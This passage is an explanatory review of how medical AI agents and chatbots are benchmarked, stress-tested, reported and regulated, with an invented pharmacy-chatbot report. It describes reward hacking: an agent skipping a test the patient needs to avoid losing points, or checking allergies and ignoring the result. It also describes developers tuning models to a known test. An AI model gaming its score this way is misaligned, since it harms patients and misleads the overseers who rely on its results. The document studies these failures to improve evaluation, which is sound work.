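All these measures score an answer. An agent also takes actions such as ordering tests, and two agents can reach the same diagnosis by very different routes. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a proposal that *PLOS Medicine* published in July, want tests to score the whole route on three measures:

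- *Action appropriateness* is whether the agent takes sensible steps at the right time.
- *Process safety* is whether it avoids dangerous ones, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons the patient can't have it.
- *Resource stewardship* is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

Two hypothetical agents each diagnose appendicitis in a 24-year-old woman. The first takes a history, orders blood tests and a pregnancy test, and then requests an ultrasound. The second orders a CT scan, which exposes her to radiation, before finding out whether she is pregnant, and then repeats the scan. Both would get full marks on an exam. Under the proposal, the second fails on process safety for the first scan and on stewardship for the repeat. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical pair of agents that issue the same correct software commands,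 but only one checks how ill the patient is.

There is seldom one correct route, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose that panels of clinicians define a range of acceptable ones. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* likewise argues that different reasoning can lead to different decisions that are all reasonable, provided that each is safe and fits the evidence. A study in the *Nature Medicine* supplement shows the danger of scoring against a fixed list. On simulated emergency cases, doctors diagnosed 78.1% correctly but requested only 38.3% of the procedures that the study counted as relevant. The agent diagnosed 87.8% correctly and requested 53.5%. The score can't show whether the doctors were careless or many of those procedures weren't needed.

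A stress test should measure resource use as well as accuracy, because an agent's extra work may improve results only slightly. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* found that agents were only modestly more accurate than ordinary language models, while processing more than ten times as much text and taking more than twice as long. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed this extra text and time. Newer agents may be more efficient.

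*MedHarnessBench* (2026) turns resource use into a single number. It averages the scores *s* of the indicators *I* for each resource *r*, and then averages across the set of resources *A*:

$$g_{\text{resource}} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{r \in A} \frac{1}{|I_r|} \sum_{i \in I_r} s_r(i)$$

This formula weights every resource equally, regardless of cost. If the resources were computing time, software commands and scans, an agent that used the first two perfectly but wasted every scan would still score 0.67. A hospital would do better to weight each resource by its cost and its risk to the patient.

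Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn about *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without becoming more useful. An agent that loses points for each test may skip one the patient needs. An agent that gains points for safety checks may look up the patient's allergies and ignore what it finds. Scoring whether later actions fit the result of each check would catch the second problem. Their proposal is a perspective article without an experiment, and they concede that realistic simulated clinics and continuing expert input will be expensive. They would require stricter tests for agents that act on their own than for those that advise a clinician.

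A good process may not help patients, either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to the Nairobi trial, where better notes brought no clear benefit to patients, and notes that healthcare has adopted quality measures on weak evidence before. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* takes nearly the opposite view, that process should be the main measure and that a lack of short-term benefit shouldn't count against an agent whose process has improved. This is reasonable for kidney disease, which can take years to progress, but it shouldn't become an excuse for never showing a benefit. A hospital can guard against that by writing down, along with the other pass marks, which outcome it expects to improve and by what date.

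## How stress tests are reported and what regulators require

The original test of ChatGPT Health named the underlying model and released its vignettes, which helped other researchers check it. Many papers omit these details, and without them nobody can work out why two tests of the same system disagree. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should include. Authors fill them in, and journals can require this for publication.

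### Which guideline covers which study

The right reporting guideline depends on the type of study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the guidelines for AI in healthcare. Three of the guidelines in the table below have their own papers: *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), and *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, which introduces CHART. The last column gives a study of each type, though some of these studies came out before the guideline.

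| Guideline | Type of study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | Melanoma classifiers compared with dermatologists |
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or evaluating a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome | Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Building or evaluating a language model for a health task | *ClinicalBench*'s questions about hospital records |
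| CHART | Health advice or evidence summaries from a chatbot | The triage test of ChatGPT Health |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use of a decision-support system with real patients | AMIE in Boston |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trial of an AI system | AI Consult in Nairobi |

The categories overlap. ChatGPT Health is a language model as well as a chatbot, so its testers could reasonably use both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM.

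### What the checklists cover

TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items, including one on how users should handle poor-quality or missing input. That item applies only to papers that develop a model. A hospital evaluating a finished product doesn't have to address it, although the hospital is more likely than the developer to know about its own blurred scans and broken data feeds. TRIPOD-LLM extends the item to evaluations but places it in the discussion section, where authors can satisfy it by describing what users should do with bad input, without testing the model on any.

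Both checklists cover exclusions better. Authors must give reasons for omitting any data, so a researcher who excluded every blurred photograph would have to disclose it. TRIPOD+AI also covers the eligibility criteria, how participants moved through the study and the amount of missing data.

TRIPOD+AI, the older of the two guidelines, is stricter about subgroups. Authors following it report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients. The corresponding TRIPOD-LLM item mentions neither subgroups nor confidence intervals, and leaves fairness and statistical uncertainty to the discussion section. This gap is unfortunate because the conclusions of several language-model tests described earlier were based on 50 cases or fewer.

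TRIPOD-LLM is much more specific about the model than TRIPOD+AI. Authors give the model's name, version and last training date, and describe the prompts and settings. If the model runs on a company's servers, authors evaluating it also give the test date. Dates matter because the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out. TRIPOD+AI has no item on the version number, though authors evaluating a model must describe how they obtained its predictions.

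Some guidelines also cover individual mistakes. TRIPOD-LLM includes the presence and type of errors in tasks such as answering questions or summarising notes. CHART covers potentially harmful responses, according to the same chatbot comparison. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* lists what authors should describe, including the skills users need, the setting, and how inputs and outputs are handled. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review, also lists the analysis of error cases.

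DECIDE-AI comes closest to covering the problems that nurses had in Thailand. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, starts with the intended patients, the intended users and the system's planned place in patient care. The guideline also covers safety and human factors, meaning how people work with the system. A paper on the Thai clinics that covered all of this would have had to explain what happened after the system rejected a photograph.

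Neither TRIPOD+AI nor TRIPOD-LLM has an item on perturbations, so a paper that tested a model only on clean exam questions could complete either checklist in full. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model and isn't a tool for judging a study's quality. TRIPOD-LLM also limits its items on protocols and registration to studies in healthcare settings. Someone running a stress test outside those settings could therefore choose the pass mark after seeing the results without having to disclose it on the checklist.

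### How well researchers follow them

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial reported 90% of the items, although only ten trials said they had used the guideline and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. But trial reports often omitted the algorithm's version, and without it a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

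Reporting is worse for language models. None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full, and three gave no information about them. Only one of the eight cited a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* also found that studies often omitted details of prompting and data. Some of these studies may have been under way before the TRIPOD-LLM guideline appeared in January 2025, so studies from the next few years will better show whether it improves reporting.

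### A one-page report

A stress test report needs a few items that the existing checklists lack. The table below reports an invented test of the pharmacy chatbot, and its last column shows whether TRIPOD-LLM covers each item.

| What to report | Invented example | In TRIPOD-LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Chatbot version 2.1, default settings, tested 1–5 September 2026 | Yes |
| Intended use | Advises adults on over-the-counter medicines, with a pharmacist on call | Yes |
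| Source of cases | Random sample of 538 customer messages from 12 branches | Yes |
| Exclusions | 38 messages: 21 not in English, 17 about opening hours | Yes |
| Perturbations, with frequency and strength | Typing errors: one word in ten misspelled, as in 30% of real messages. Missing fact: one necessary fact deleted, as in 25% of real messages. Two pharmacists checked every altered message | No |
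| Exact prompts | Full instructions and all messages in an appendix. The chatbot could ask questions | Partly |
| Graders and their agreement | Two pharmacists, who agreed on 93% of replies (kappa 0.73) | Yes |
| Pass mark, set in advance | Loss of no more than 5 points, including the margin of error | No |
| Clean result | 90.0% correct (95% interval 87.1 to 92.3) | Partly |
| Result with typing errors | 84.0% (80.5 to 87.0), a loss of 6.0 points (3.3 to 8.7). Failed | No |
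| Result with a missing fact | 80.0% (76.3 to 83.3), a loss of 10.0 points (6.2 to 13.8). Failed | No |
| Unchanged messages sent twice | 3% of answers changed between right and wrong | Partly |
| Worst failures | Recommended ibuprofen to a customer who mentioned a "stomack ulser". All seven dangerous replies printed in full | Partly |
| Human comparison | Pharmacists on 100 of the messages: 95% clean, 93% with typing errors, 88% with a missing fact | Yes |
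| Funding | Paid for by the chatbot's developer, run by the pharmacy chain | Yes |

Comparing the chatbot with pharmacists helps explain its failures. When the messages contained typing errors, the pharmacists lost only 2 points, which suggests that most of the messages were still readable, while the chatbot lost 6. When a fact was missing, the pharmacists lost 7 points and the chatbot 10, so the task was probably harder. The pharmacists' figures are rough because they answered only 100 messages in each condition.

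The line on worst failures is the easiest to leave out, but it may be the most useful to the pharmacy. An accuracy of 84% doesn't show that the chatbot can miss an ulcer, which ibuprofen can cause to bleed. Readers who see the chatbot's actual reply can judge how serious the mistake is.

### The evidence behind marketed devices

By 5 December 2025, the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of these devices. They collected trial numbers from the FDA's device summaries, searched for publications linked to those trials, and separately searched for studies of patient outcomes.

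| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measured a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient-centred outcome is one that matters directly to the patient, such as survival, a stroke, or the ability to return to work. Twenty-eight of the 34 trials mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and only nine enrolled more than 500 people. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Radiology has by far the most devices, but Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for 3 of its 1,059.

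The figure of 34 is slightly generous because a table in the paper classes four of the trials as retrospective, although the abstract describes them all as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data.

In other respects the count is probably too low. Some FDA summaries were inaccessible, others may omit trials that began after authorisation, and companies may have unpublished tests. The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested" is therefore too strong. The study is good evidence that doctors and patients can seldom find public proof of benefit, but weaker evidence that none exists.

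The study also has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show whether AI devices have less evidence behind them than other devices do. The researchers didn't sort the devices by risk either. Software that measures the size of an organ on a scan may not need a trial of its effect on survival, because radiologists can check the measurement by hand.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Neither study counted stress tests, so it remains unknown how many manufacturers tested their products with blurred images or missing values before selling them.

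### Rules in the United States, Europe and the UK

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway. A manufacturer that shows its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale doesn't need to run a new prospective trial. The older product may have reached the market the same way, so a gap in the evidence for the first device can carry over to later ones, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out. Manufacturers of new kinds of device must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on an older product, and manufacturers of the highest-risk devices must submit clinical evidence before approval.

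The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that manufacturers describe their test data, report performance in subgroups and plan how to monitor the device after release. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect a decline. Neither document requires a stress test.

The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on some future updates in advance, in a Predetermined Change Control Plan. The plan could sensibly include a stress test, with the manufacturer committing to run every new version on the same blurred or incomplete cases before release.

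The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a stress test. As passed in 2024, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy and robustness at which the manufacturer tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that level.

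These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15 and regulates AI devices under its general medical device regulations. Since 2024 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has run AI Airlock, a programme that works with companies on the regulatory problems raised by particular AI products. In 2021 the agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that devices should be tested under clinically relevant conditions, with account taken of the clinical environment and the inputs to the device.

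All these rules depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore fall outside device law, and so be exempt from any stricter testing of authorised devices, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

#### Whether any framework requires a measured stress gap

In the AI-MASLD paper, Shen and colleagues claim that no regulatory framework explicitly requires manufacturers to measure the gap between clean and stressed performance. The only source they cite for this is 2024 World Health Organization guidance on the ethics of large AI models, which is too narrow a basis for a claim about every framework.

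The claim still holds for the rules described above, on a strict reading of "explicitly". A manufacturer could meet Article 13 by stating that its classifier is 90% accurate and that blurred images may reduce this. It wouldn't have to test the same cases with clean and blurred images and publish the difference. Regulators can still ask a particular manufacturer for such a test, and technical standards written to support the AI Act could eventually specify one.

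### The dispute over compulsory tests

In an April 2026 editorial, *Nature Medicine* called for clear, shared standards of evidence for medical AI, covering how to test the tools, which measures to use and what to compare them with. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, the editorial argues that claims about the clinical impact of AI are increasingly common, while evidence of value to patients, doctors or health systems remains scarce. There is no agreement on how much evidence should support such a claim, and hospitals may adopt tools too early as a result.

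This is an argument for standards of evidence in general, and a compulsory stress test would be only one way to meet them. Punto Informatico's own article reports that models fail to reach the correct diagnosis more than 80% of the time when symptoms are ambiguous. That figure comes from the all-or-nothing scoring used by Rao and colleagues, and partial credit gives a much lower failure rate. Requiring the scoring method to appear beside the result would make such misunderstandings less likely.

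Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to go further and require three stages of evidence. Manufacturers would first test a device on stored data from varied groups of patients, then in a prospective study of at least 500 people and, after clearance, in a multicentre trial that measures outcomes in at least 2,000 people. The first stage could easily include degraded inputs, though the proposal doesn't mention them.

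The last stage looks too small for its purpose. If 1,000 patients get the device, 1,000 don't, and 2% of the second group have a serious complication, the trial would miss even a halving of that rate about half the time. The researchers in Nairobi estimated that rarer outcomes, such as death, would need a far larger trial.

#### Cost and delay

Abulibdeh and colleagues also explain why companies avoid trials. Trials are expensive, investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without such proof. Combining data from several hospitals is difficult. By the time a trial ends, the company may have replaced the version it tested.

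Most of these objections apply much less to stress tests. A manufacturer can run thousands of altered cases in days, as CRAFT-MD did with its simulated conversations, and repeat them on the next version before release.

Checking the altered cases and sampling local records take staff time, though, and the cost isn't trivial. A large company could spread it over many customers more easily than a small one. A delay can also harm patients when the alternative is poor, as it was for Thai patients who waited weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs.

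#### Tests that become targets

A compulsory test gives developers a strong reason to prepare for that specific test. If the rules specified five kinds of blur, developers could train on those five and still sell a classifier that failed on a scratched lens. The test of the newer bone-age network had the same limitation. Keeping the test cases secret would help, but a regulator would need the staff and patient data to keep replacing them.

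If manufacturers design their own tests, they could choose faults too mild to affect the device's performance. A rule could require them to justify each fault and its severity with records from the clinics where the device will be used.

#### Setting the pass mark

It is also hard to say how large a loss should disqualify a system. Shen and colleagues propose passing a model only if it reverses fewer than 15% of its initially correct answers under stress, averaged over two of their probes. GPT-5 scored 16.2% and would fail. With one fewer reversal among the 40 contradictory cases, it would have scored 14.7% and passed. The paper recommends GPT-5 for emergency triage, with human oversight for cases that contain many contradictions.

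Shen and colleagues accept that their 240 cases are too few for regulatory approval. The cases came from clinicians at a single institution, and nobody has checked the thresholds against harm to patients. They also say their rankings can go out of date, because each applies to one version of a model at one time.

Because the evidence is so limited, requiring manufacturers to publish stress-test results would be easier to defend than setting a national pass mark. Manufacturers would report performance on the same cases under clean and stressed conditions, along with the number of cases and the margin of error. A hospital where a radiologist reads every scan could then accept a larger drop in performance than a pharmacy whose customers act on a chatbot's advice alone.
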